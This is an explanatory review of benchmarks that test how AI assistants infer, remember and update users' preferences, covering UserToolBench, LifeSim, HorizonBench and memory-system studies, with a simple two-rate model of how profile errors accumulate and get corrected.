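A wrong inference about a user can do more damage when an assistant books hotels than when it suggests films. In *UserToolBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply a user's preferences when they take actions. They built ten user profiles from real interaction records with identifying details removed, then had language models simulate the users' requests and write reference solutions that fit the profiles. A model under test sees the history, the request and the available tools, but not the profile. If a user asks for a hotel near an airport without naming a budget, the model has to infer the budget from the user's past behaviour.

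GLM-5 did best of nine models, matching the reference tool calls and settings 49.4 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 matched them 32.0 per cent of the time, although 67.7 per cent of its attempts completed the request under a looser standard that accepts other valid routes. Misread preferences do not account for the whole gap. Among the failures that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 41 and 54 per cent, depending on the model, violated one of the user's constraints. Errors in the order of steps, or in how one step fed the next, were far more common, appearing in 82 to 97 per cent, and a failure could involve both kinds of error.

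Models did not reliably do better with more history. GPT-5.4's score fell from 52 per cent in the first third of the interactions to 31 per cent in the last, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 30 to 45 per cent. The later requests may be harder, because the method for generating them encouraged requests that depend on earlier tasks.

An assistant that doesn't know the user's budget could also ask, and Yin and colleagues give credit for a question when the history doesn't contain the answer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes asking the whole task. Its simulated users have up to three hidden preferences and volunteer nothing, and the assistant can ask up to ten questions, one per turn. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food wants restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, restaurant style and then dietary restrictions,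 and found the preference in three turns. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, then about regional dishes and festivals, and didn't reach dietary restrictions until the fifth turn.

Across this task and two others (summarizing and twenty questions), success rates ranged from 32 to 98 per cent and generally fell as the number of hidden preferences rose. The scoring is generous because the assistant attempts a full answer after every turn, and the conversation counts as a success if any attempt satisfies the judge, even by luck. All four assistants in the study are several generations old.

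### Why an answer goes wrong

A model that recommends weightlifting to the makeup artist may have failed to pick out the flash-mob conversation from the filler. It may have picked out the conversation but inferred the wrong preference, for example that she wants more variety at the gym. Or it may have correctly inferred that she dislikes gym routines but not used that preference in its answer.

Giving the model only the relevant conversation tests for the first cause. When Guo and colleagues did this for the two implicit ways of expressing a preference, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered 95 to 97 per cent of both the multiple-choice and the true-or-false questions. So even a small model can make most of the inferences RealPref requires when it reads only the relevant conversation, and its failures with a full history probably come from missing the cue or not using it.

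PersonaMem-v2 gives clearer evidence of wrong conclusions. The stereotype gap could have either of the first two causes, since a model that missed the cue would also fall back on what people like the user usually want. A missed cue is a weaker explanation for the 17.5 per cent on other people's preferences, because a model that missed the cue should do about as well as guessing, while one that found it and attributed the preference to the user would do worse.

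The one-sentence reminder adds no information about the user, yet with 142,000 tokens of history it improved the GPT-5 models' answers about as much as retrieved passages or worked examples did. This is evidence for the third cause, because it means these models could already find many of the preferences they had failed to apply. With 247,000 tokens, retrieved passages helped them most, which suggests that they were now also missing cues.

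UserToolBench's main scores don't distinguish between the causes, because a booking at the wrong price looks the same whatever caused it. The question-asking test is more informative because its transcripts show whether the user ever revealed the preference. If the Mumbai visitor has just said that she avoids spicy food and the assistant still recommends a spicy curry restaurant, a missed cue is unlikely to be the cause.

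The most direct way to check for unused knowledge is to pair a direct question with a task, as Feng and colleagues do. If the model answers correctly but then acts wrongly, that points to the third cause. If it answers wrongly, the other two causes remain possible, and giving the model only the relevant passage can help to tell them apart. RealPref contains the material to run this second check on every preference a user expresses, but Guo and colleagues ran it on only one model, which was neither of the GPT-5 models whose performance fell most as histories grew.

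## LifeSim: recovering a user's profile over ten life events

In LifeSim, which Duan and colleagues at Fudan University released in March 2026, an assistant talks with a simulated user about ten events in that user's life. The assistant's mistakes about the user can affect what the user says next, unlike in RealPref, where the model reads a finished history. In one version of the test, the assistant carries a summary of the user's preferences, including any mistakes, from each event to the next.

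### Building a user and a life

A LifeSim user has 15 demographic attributes (such as age and education), a personality described by the Big Five traits, and a set of long-term preferences. These preferences include how much the user values autonomy, avoids conflict or wants detailed answers, and they stay the same across all ten events.

Duan and colleagues give each user a daily life by matching the profile to a real person's movements, taken from a year of check-ins in New York and Tokyo on the location-sharing app Foursquare, and adding the weather. At each stop, an event may occur at random, and it becomes more likely the longer the user has gone without one. When one occurs, a language model generates three situations that would suit the person and the place, one with a physical cause, one with a psychological cause and one with a cause in the surroundings. The program then looks up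 nine similar situations in a collection of about 113,000, each paired with a request that the researchers adapted from real people's questions to chatbots. A model ranks the nine by plausibility, and the program draws one at random, with at least a 63 per cent chance of choosing the top-ranked one. A last step adjusts the details to fit the user.

In one of the resulting events, a user jogging in a city park on a breezy Sunday twists an ankle on gravel. The user wants quick relief and advice about running on uneven ground. The user also hopes to avoid the same injury in future, but won't ask about that directly.

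Another language model, Qwen3 32B, plays the user. Before each message, it checks whether the assistant is repeating earlier advice, chooses an emotion and decides whether to continue. Its instructions are to reflect the user's preferences fully and to respond with "mild disapproval or a subtle correction" when the assistant goes against them. LifeSim's users therefore give an assistant some chance to notice a mistake, unlike the simulators that Zhou and colleagues found changing course without comment. The instructions also forbid revealing personal information directly, which makes the profile harder to infer.

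Three annotators rated the simulated users' consistency with their profiles at more than 92 out of 100. But a user can be consistent with a profile without revealing it. For example, someone who hates confrontation may ask about a sore ankle in the same words as anyone else. The paper also prints one sequence of events about "a middle-aged, married man" under the profile of an anxious young woman. This may be only a mistake in preparing the example, but an assistant could not recover a profile from conversations that contradict it.

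### What one conversation reveals

The benchmark, LifeSim-Eval, has 120 users with ten events each, or 1,200 conversations, spread over eight areas of life such as diet, travel and care of the elderly. In its basic test, the assistant handles each event without any history, in a conversation of up to 20 turns. It then guesses whether each of the user's preferences is low or high. Profile recovery is the share of these guesses that match the profile:

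recovery = (1/D) × Σ 1[guess for preference d = true value of preference d]

D is the number of preferences, and the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Duan and colleagues average the result over all conversations and multiply by 100.

Most of the 14 models tested scored close to 60. Flipping a coin for every preference would score about 50, and a model that correctly inferred one preference in five and flipped a coin for the rest would score 60. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

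| Assistant | Profile recovery | Explicit requests recognized | Implicit requests recognized | Replies showing rigid reasoning (%) | Replies ending in a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.0 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 30.8 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 63.4 | 80.6 | 59.3 | 23.5 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 13.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.7 | 67.8 | 35.8 | 62.7 | 13.7 |
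| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 79.5 | 52.2 | 11.2 | 16.6 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 59.8 | 76.4 | 44.3 | 16.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 70.3 | 40.3 | 64.2 | 12.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 57.1 | 76.9 | 43.7 | 23.4 | 2.0 |

Scores range from 57.1 to 65.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had an advantage because it also generated the life events. Without the two DeepSeek entries, the best score is 61.8. GPT-5 is less than two points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. All the models are now about a year old or older, but such a small difference between strong and weak ones suggests that a newer assistant wouldn't recover much more from one conversation, perhaps because the conversation contains little evidence of the user's preferences. The paper gives no score for a model that hasn't seen the conversation, so the baseline is uncertain. If most users were high on a particular preference, a model could score above 50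 by always guessing "high".

The pattern is much clearer for requests, where every assistant recognized more of the explicit ones than the implicit ones, by between 21 and 33 points. An explicit request is something the user asks for, such as relief for the ankle. An implicit request is something a good answer should cover even though the user doesn't ask for it, such as preventing another injury. It is usually a need of the moment, so it differs from an implicit preference. Before each reply, the assistant wrote down what it thought the user wanted, and model judges compared these guesses with a list of up to five requests.

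Three model judges scored the requests, and all three also took part as assistants. Their average agreed well with human annotators, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Profile recovery relies on an exact comparison rather than model judges, and Duan and colleagues' published code leaves it out of the seven measures that the judges score.

### Rejected suggestions and unasked questions

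Duan and colleagues read through the conversations and noticed that assistants often kept to their first approach after the user had rejected it. One user, a young man who trains for rowing, wants a single tool that vets, scores and schedules training partners. The assistant suggests combining an online form with a spreadsheet. He replies that he has tried both and wants something more streamlined, but the assistant suggests them again, adding a calendar app. GPT-4o labelled between 11 and 64 per cent of replies, depending on the assistant, as showing this rigid reasoning. The mistaken early assumption here is about the task rather than the user, but an assistant that still recommends a spreadsheet after two complaints seems unlikely to give up a belief about its user after one.

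Assistants also seldom asked questions. Another user wants to burn fat and would prefer something low-impact, such as swimming. The assistant recommends strength training, then squats and deadlifts, then high-intensity intervals. When the user says he doesn't want to run or do high-impact workouts, it tells him to choose exercises he feels comfortable with, but it never asks what he likes. The researchers measured how often assistants asked questions by counting replies that end in one. This measure is crude because it includes offers such as "Shall I write you a plan?" and misses useful questions in the middle of a reply.

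Neither habit was strongly related to profile recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended 30 times as many replies with a question as gpt-oss 120B, yet it recovered only 1.1 points more of the profile. Its questions may have been about the task, or the simulated users, who were instructed to keep personal information to themselves, may have revealed little in their answers.

### Ten events and a rewritten summary

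The long version of the test covers ten conversations, which should reveal more about the user than one. The assistant writes a summary of the user's preferences after the first event and revises it after each of the others. The summary goes into the assistant's instructions for the next conversation, so it influences what the assistant says and later concludes.

Keeping a summary generally helped, but not every model improved from event to event. Recovery rose clearly for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, while for Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 27B it stayed nearly flat or slipped. An appendix includes results for more models, with similar trends in all but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan and colleagues attribute these exceptions largely to noise that builds up over long conversations. They say a model that reasons poorly about profiles fails to find the user's real preferences in this noise, and then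 carries its wrong predictions forward.

The explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it, and it fits some models better than others. Llama 3.1 8B was weak from the start, with the second-lowest recovery on single events. Qwen3 32B started stronger, scoring 61.7 on single events, about the same as the smaller Qwen3 14B (61.8), but only the 14B model clearly improved over ten events. In the Gemma family, the larger model did slightly better on single events but worse over the sequence. In these cases, the problem is probably how the model maintains its summary rather than how well it reads a conversation.

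The explanation also combines two causes that call for different remedies. Noise would make a model misread new evidence regardless of its earlier conclusions, while carried-over error would make it repeat or build on earlier mistakes. Another of the paper's tests offers some evidence about noise alone. Other models wrote histories for 100 users, running to more than 14,000 tokens at ten events, and each assistant handled only the final event. The history didn't contain the assistant's own earlier mistakes, but it still satisfied fewer implicit requests as the history grew. Length or distance can therefore reduce performance without any faulty summary, even in histories that are short by RealPref's standards. However, this test measured whether assistants satisfied requests, not whether they recovered the user's profile.

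A flat line might also mean that the later events revealed nothing new about the user. For example, a twisted ankle and a question about lunch may both leave it unclear whether a user avoids conflict. Two models kept improving, which suggests there was more to learn, but each assistant held its own conversations and so saw somewhat different evidence.

Finally, rewriting alone can damage a summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference can grow stronger each time a model condenses its notes. "Ruth likes quick recipes on weeknights" might become "likes quick recipes" and then "dislikes cooking", although Ruth said nothing new. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on notes about how to solve visual puzzles, rather than notes about a user. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct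 solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without notes. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, but only 53 per cent by the tenth round when it revised them after each puzzle. Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, but in ten repeated runs on a wider set its average still fell from 58.5 to 38.5 per cent. The solutions were correct throughout, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting.

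### A two-rate model of error and correction

A simple model shows what repeated rewriting can do to a profile. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from LifeSim. Suppose that in each session a right entry turns wrong with probability a, and a wrong entry becomes right with probability b. If w is the share of entries that are wrong, then after one more session

new w = w × (1 − b) + (1 − w) × a

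The first part is the wrong entries that stay wrong, and the second is the right entries that turn wrong. The share stops changing when the two kinds of change balance, which happens at

w* = a / (a + b)

After t sessions, the share has covered most or little of the distance to that point, depending on the rates:

w after t sessions = w* + (starting w − w*) × (1 − a − b)^t

The table gives the percentage of wrong entries for three values of b, with a set to 0.05 and 40 per cent of entries wrong at the start. LifeSim's assistants have roughly that share wrong after one event.

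| After session | b = 0.20 | b = 0.075 | b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| 3 | 28 | 40 | 46 |
| 5 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | 21 | 40 | 56 |
| In the long run | 20 | 40 | 71 |

All three systems add errors at the same rate, so whether a profile improves or decays depends only on how quickly the system corrects them. The line in the middle column is flat because, in each session, 3 per cent of all entries turn wrong and another 3 per cent become right. A system that never changed its profile would produce the same flat line. Telling the two apart requires the revision rate, which *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured for several models but LifeSim's straight trend lines don't show.

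In the model, a bad start also matters for longer when b is lower. Suppose one user's profile begins with 40 per cent of its entries wrong and another's with 20 per cent. After ten sessions, their error rates differ by about one percentage point if b is 0.20, but by almost ten points if b is 0.02.

So far the errors persist but don't spread, because a stays the same however many entries are wrong. Ruth's case was worse, since the assistant took her question about lentils as further support for the note that she was vegetarian. We can allow for spreading by making a rise with the share of wrong entries, for instance a = 0.05 + 0.2w. Then even if the system corrects a fifth of its mistakes every session (b = 0.20), it makes almost no progress, and the profile settles at 39 per cent wrong instead of 20.

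### Measuring the two rates

LifeSim does not vary a model's earlier conclusions while keeping the evidence the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simple task in which a model keeps a running total over many turns. It replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. Any further loss when the history contained errors had to come from those errors. Accuracy fell for both reasons, though length hardly affected the largest models tested. Those models still made more mistakes when their history contained errors.

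Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not show the second effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That may not carry over to user profiles. Sinha and colleagues inspected the reasoning and saw that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, whereas a model is supposed to refer to a stored profile.

For LifeSim, a researcher could keep the conversations fixed and create two versions of the summary after the fifth event. One would correctly record that the user dislikes high-impact exercise, and the other would record the opposite. The model would then update each version after reading the same sixth conversation, in which the user gives clear evidence of this preference. The rate at which the correct entry becomes wrong is a, and the rate at which the wrong entry is corrected is b.

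If noise were the only problem, the model would end up wrong equally often whether it started right or wrong. If it carries errors over, it would end up wrong more often after a wrong start. The difference between the two error rates would be 1 − a − b, which also determines how long a bad start lasts in the two-rate model. Repeating the runs with unrelated conversation mixed in would then show how much noise raises the error rates.

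Frozen conversations would miss one way that errors persist. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out that a faulty note shapes what an assistant does, and the record of those actions can lead it to write the same note again, even after the original is deleted. An assistant that has wrongly noted that a user likes intense exercise will keep suggesting it, and the next summary may reflect those suggestions. To catch this, the researcher would also have to let the assistant hold the sixth conversation itself. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store only the records and draw new conclusions from them for each task. This beat seven alternatives in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but the tasks were household simulations, shopping and science experiments, and none involved learning about a person.

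Existing studies give only a rough idea of the two rates. For a, *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 memories that two systems had written from simulated conversations. Between 17 and 21 per cent had no adequate support in the history, even after a wider search for evidence. Some of these combined true facts into a false one. For example, a system might note that someone moved to Boston because of a new job when the person had mentioned only the move and the job. When a second model checked each memory before it was stored, it let through between 59 and 89 per cent of the unsupported ones. These figures describe newly written memories, so they are better evidence of how many entries start out wrong than of how many turn wrong later.

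The closest thing to b is Chen and colleagues' test of six memory systems. Some of the researchers work for the maker of MemOS, the system that did best. When something in a simulated user's life changed, the systems correctly updated between 5 and 62 per cent of the memories that needed it. The researchers then added irrelevant conversation, lengthening each user's history from about 160,000 tokens to a million. Four systems got worse, with one falling from 25.5 to 1.5 per cent, while MemOS and one other improved slightly. Almost all the failures were omissions, often because the system had never stored the original fact. Updating a changed fact is also easier than noticing that a note was wrong all along, since the user usually mentions the change.

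Some designers try to prevent errors by updating less often. RGMem, a memory system by Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), revises its higher-level conclusions about a user only after enough new evidence has accumulated, and keeps a separate record of evidence that conflicts with the main pattern. It scored nine points higher than the best rival system on PersonaMem. But in the two-rate model, waiting for evidence lowers b as well as a. If it lowers both in the same proportion, the long-run share of wrong entries stays the same and the profile just takes longer to reach it. Waiting helps if evidence for true preferences keeps appearing and evidence for false ones doesn't. With this rule, one vegetarian recipe wouldn't have been enough to list Ruth as a vegetarian. But if her friend came to dinner every week, the recipes would eventually pass the threshold, and a single roast chicken wouldn't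 then be enough to change the profile back.

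## HorizonBench: preferences that changed after the user stated them

An assistant can correctly infer and store a user's preference and still be wrong six months later because the preference has changed. In HorizonBench, life events change the simulated users' preferences, whereas LifeSim's users keep the same preferences throughout. Li and colleagues released a revised version of the HorizonBench paper on 19 November 2026. It reports a smaller effect than the first version and adds a survey of real people and a test that separates finding the evidence from drawing the right conclusion.

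### From first statement to test question

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash) each generated six months of events and conversations for 120 users, 360 in total. A user's history averages about 160 conversations and 163,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 400-page book. A program records each user's preferences and the links between them, so a new diet can also change which restaurants the user likes. Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing two to five preferences at once. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what they now prefer.

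In the paper's opening example, a user likes to discuss philosophy in the Socratic style, where the assistant answers her questions with further questions. She later becomes a chief executive, and the program changes her preference to direct answers organized around a framework. She doesn't tell the assistant this. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the right reply sets out a framework. A reply that asks what respect means to her would follow the preference she originally expressed, which is now out of date.

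Of the five possible replies, one follows the current preference, one follows the outdated preference if there is one, and the rest follow other plausible preferences of the same kind. Li and colleagues print a full set of options for another user, who owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she enjoys replies in the form of stories. Her restaurant then has a fire, she wins a heritage award, and she runs for city council. After these events, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant for "a confidence jolt". The options, all of which would suit someone nervous about a debate, are a story, a three-step plan, a series of reflective questions, a list of quick tips, and an invitation to breathe together.

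Li and colleagues checked whether people could infer the new preferences, since it isn't obvious that a candidate for city council would stop liking stories. For each of 60 items, three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose among five possible current preferences. The majority agreed with the program 87 per cent of the time. In a separate check, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read 5,000 replies one at a time and correctly named the preference each reply was meant to express in about 82 per cent of cases. Most items therefore have an answer that can be inferred, though a perfect score is probably not achievable.

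The annotators had an easier task than an assistant would, because the researchers had already picked out the preference to consider. Their agreement also shows only that people share expectations about, for example, new chief executives. A real new chief executive might still enjoy Socratic questions, and an assistant that stopped asking them because of her promotion would be inferring too much.

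### Small gaps on a very hard test

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8 per cent of the time. The average was 26.3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options.

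These differences are real but small. The models got 72.1 per cent of questions about unchanged preferences wrong. On changed preferences, their extra tendency to choose the outdated reply accounts for about three more wrong answers in every 100 questions. Most of HorizonBench's difficulty therefore comes from something other than changes in preferences.

The share of errors in which models chose the outdated reply also depends on which model wrote the items. It was 38.2 per cent on items written by o3, but 25.7 per cent on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 per cent on those by Gemini 3 Flash, both close to chance. The first version of the paper reported a rate of over a third, which fits only the o3 items. The gap in accuracy varies less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three sets.

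Ten models, including GPT-5 at 13.5 per cent, scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, mostly because the benchmark kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the full history. If the five had been guessing independently, about a third of the candidate questions would have survived this filter (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Only 9.4 per cent did, so the models must often have picked the right reply without the full history. The filter removed those questions and kept the ones where models are more likely to pick a wrong reply than the right one. A model that makes little use of the history and tends to pick the same replies as the filter models will therefore score below chance.

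In the first version, Li and colleagues attributed the low scores to the outdated replies, but GPT-5 scored only 15.4 per cent on unchanged preferences, where no reply is outdated. When the researchers relaxed the filter to keep questions that only three of the five models had got wrong, the average score rose by 11.9 points, and GPT-5 reached 21.5 per cent. The absolute scores therefore depend as much on the filter as on the models, so comparisons within the benchmark are more informative.

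### Finding the evidence or drawing the conclusion

A model that gives the new chief executive a Socratic reply may have missed the conversation about her promotion, or failed to conclude from it that her preference had changed. To find out which, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. This reduced the median input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In a further version, they added one sentence in which the user says that her preference changed after the event and states the new one.

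| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: right (%) | GPT-6 Astra: outdated (%) | Gemini 4 Argon: right (%) | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
| Relevant conversations and the stated change | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 | 17.0 |

Neither model did better when given only the relevant conversations, so difficulty finding them in a long history can't be the main problem. The added sentence raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11, which suggests that both models had often failed to infer the change.

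Two controls support this interpretation for Astra. A paraphrase that avoided the words in the program's record still added 17 points, and a sentence about clearing out an email inbox added nothing. The evidence is weaker for Argon. The paraphrase added about 7 points, and the inbox sentence added about 5, perhaps because it mentioned the life event again. So only part of Argon's 11-point gain may come from learning the new preference.

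In 91 of the 200 items, the user later expressed the new preference. The other 109 are the purest test of inference, because the life event is the only evidence of the change. On these, when given the relevant conversations, Astra scored 20.2 per cent, no better than guessing, while Argon scored 51.4 per cent. A current model can evidently make this inference, but these two leading models differ greatly in how well they do it.

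Outdated preferences may also account for a larger share of errors in these models than in the 25 older ones. With the full history, Astra chose the outdated reply in 41 per cent of its errors and Argon in 53 per cent, compared with an average of 29.2 per cent for the older models. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose. But a model that usually understands what kinds of reply a user likes has fewer other ways to be wrong, so outdated preferences could account for more of its remaining errors.

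Even when the change was stated explicitly, Astra chose the outdated reply about a quarter of the time. Reporting the latest preference seems easier. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested models on conversations in which the user explicitly updates a preference and later mentions the old one as a past preference. When asked for the latest preference, GPT-4o never gave the old one. Qwen2.5-7B gave it 14.8 per cent of the time, and 36.7 per cent when the old preference was mentioned closer to the question.

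Li and colleagues also tested histories in which the user last expressed the preference at most two weeks before the question. The average score on unchanged preferences was still only 31.4 per cent, and the gap between unchanged and changed preferences was 5.7 points, though this test included only 233 changed preferences. Having users express their preferences more plainly also helped little. Average accuracy on the o3 items was 27.9 per cent when users were explicit and 26.4 per cent when they only hinted.

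### Why retrieval and stored notes do not solve it

To a retrieval system, a question about being respected or liked resembles the chief executive's earlier talks about philosophy, in which she enjoys the Socratic style. The conversation about her promotion may share hardly any words with the question, so retrieval can work as designed and still supply only the outdated preference. Adding the promotion conversation wouldn't be enough, because the model would then have roughly what Astra and Argon had in the shortened histories.

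Li and colleagues also had both models read the relevant conversations and write up to 400 words of notes, with an instruction to record any preference that had changed and why. When answering from these notes, Astra scored 21.5 per cent and Argon 42.0, which is 5.5 and 16 points lower than when they read the conversations themselves. A model writing notes has to infer what a promotion implies before it sees the user's request. If it records the promotion and the Socratic style separately, the notes preserve the outdated preference and lose much of the context that might have cast doubt on it.

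*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0 and other memory products on a similar problem. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user cycles to work every day, then months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. Each scenario has three kinds of question. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A loaded question assumes the old situation, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" An ordinary request, such as one for this week's commuting plan, mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

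| System | Direct question (%) | Loaded question (%) | Ordinary request (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

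Adding Mem0 to GPT-4o-mini made almost no difference overall, although it helped with ordinary requests and hurt on direct questions. LightMem was the best of the five existing memory systems. On direct questions, its search results included the new evidence 77.5 per cent of the time, but ranked the old evidence first in 88 per cent of searches and the new evidence first in only 5 per cent. LightMem could have updated the old memory earlier, when it stored the new remark. It found the corresponding old memory in 60.5 per cent of cases, but classified only 3.3 per cent of those memories as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, with nothing to mark which one was current.

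When new information arrives, CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, checks each old memory that might be affected, even indirectly. It then keeps the memory, marks it as out of date, replaces it or records that the current situation is unknown. This raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent with the same underlying model. Most of the advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from loaded questions, though. On ordinary requests, which are closest to everyday use, CUPMem scored 37.5 per cent, while Gemini scored 63 per cent with no memory system.

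Some of the benchmark's correct answers would be risky to apply to a real user's profile. An assistant that permanently deleted the cycling note because of a broken leg would be wrong again once the leg healed. In another scenario, a user who is used to living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The benchmark's correct conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could just as well be on holiday in Arizona.

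### How often people's preferences change

To learn how often real preferences shift, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated 52 recurring preferences, on topics such as food, daily routine and risk, on a seven-point scale. In each survey they also described a new event they expected in the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences relevant to it. The researchers compared these ratings with ratings from two weeks later for 470 events that had happened or were under way by then.

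In 17.5 per cent of these events, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, for example from "strongly like" to neutral. This is close to the 15 per cent chance that the simulation uses. The figure depends heavily on how large a move counts as a change. It is 69.6 per cent with a threshold of one point, 45.7 per cent with two and 6.6 per cent with four.

Even large shifts were therefore fairly common, but they affected a minority of preferences. A rough calculation from the published averages puts them at about 8 per cent of all the ratings linked to events, even though participants had picked those preferences for their relevance. If someone had one such event every fortnight, and the events were independent, the chance of at least one large shift within 12 weeks would still be about two in three. So after a few months, an assistant can assume only that a preference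 probably still holds. If it recorded the date of each preference, it could treat old ones with more caution, especially after a major event.

The survey is a limited guide to other people, because all but one of the participants were under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. Some of the change in ratings must be noise, because people rarely give the same thing the same rating twice. Showing that the events caused the shifts would require repeating the calculation for preferences unconnected to any event, which the 52 recurring questions could provide. The survey helps to set how often and how far simulated preferences move, but it doesn't confirm that a particular event shifts people's preferences in the direction the program assigned.

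### Passing states and lasting traits

A person can also want different things on different days without any lasting change. Psychologists distinguish stable traits from states, which vary with the situation. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the balance between the two in 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, three per person, each from a different forum. They scored every post on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the variation, and differences between people accounted for the rest.

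If most of what an assistant sees is a passing state, then inferring stable preferences from a few conversations is unsafe. But the study can't establish how much is state, because of the way it calculates the share that belongs to lasting differences:

share between people = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The denominator includes measurement error as well as state, so a poor measure makes people look more changeable than they are. Harry and Feng (2026) note in *Personas Are Not People* that the calculation did not remove this error.

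The noise may be considerable. GPT-4o filled in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of each Reddit post, using features extracted by two different methods, and no one interviewed the users themselves. When both methods scored the same trait, their results correlated at only 0.06 on average, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one method simply gives higher or more widely spread scores. They also say that sampling error inflates their estimate of the variation between people. If they calculated it from the raw average of each person's three posts, random scores would attribute 25 per cent of the variation to differences between people, because such averages have a third of the variance of single scores and (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25. The shares they report for individual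 scales are 25 to 31 per cent.

Some of the variation is real, though. As the researchers predicted, posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on concern for security. Harry and Feng also summarize earlier research in personality psychology, in which most variation in trait-related behaviour was within people. In one theory they describe, a trait is a stable centre around which a person's states vary. Preferences may work similarly. Ruth might want a ten-minute dinner after a bad day and a slow one on Sunday, while her average over a year barely moves. A single conversation would be a poor guide to that average, but many conversations in different circumstances could reveal it.

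An assistant therefore has to ignore most deviations and act on a few. In *PreCoMem*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two opposite errors, correcting a memory because of noise and continuing to rely on one that is out of date. In PersonaMem-v3, Jiang and colleagues treated an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change, and let interests tied to a trip or a purchase expire once the occasion had passed. In conversation, though, a user may mention a promotion only once.

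Another option is to ask the user, which models seem reluctant to do. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) gave models memories that conflict in ways the record can't resolve. The models were better at describing the conflict than at asking the question whose answer would have changed their recommendation. When a user's behaviour had alternated over time, the models described the changes accurately but didn't treat them as a reason to doubt that a fixed recommendation would last.

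PreCoMem gives every belief a confidence between 0 and 1. It stores ambiguous evidence as a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7, which becomes an accepted fact only if further support raises its confidence to 0.8. A clear contradiction lowers the old belief's confidence instead of deleting the belief. In Zhong and colleagues' example, the system moves gradually from "likes coffee" to "likes tea" as evidence builds. However, its strongest correction applies only when a new message conflicts with a stored belief. News of a promotion doesn't conflict with a liking for Socratic questions, so the system might store the chief executive's new job and leave her old preference unchanged.

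## Early wrong assumptions within a single conversation

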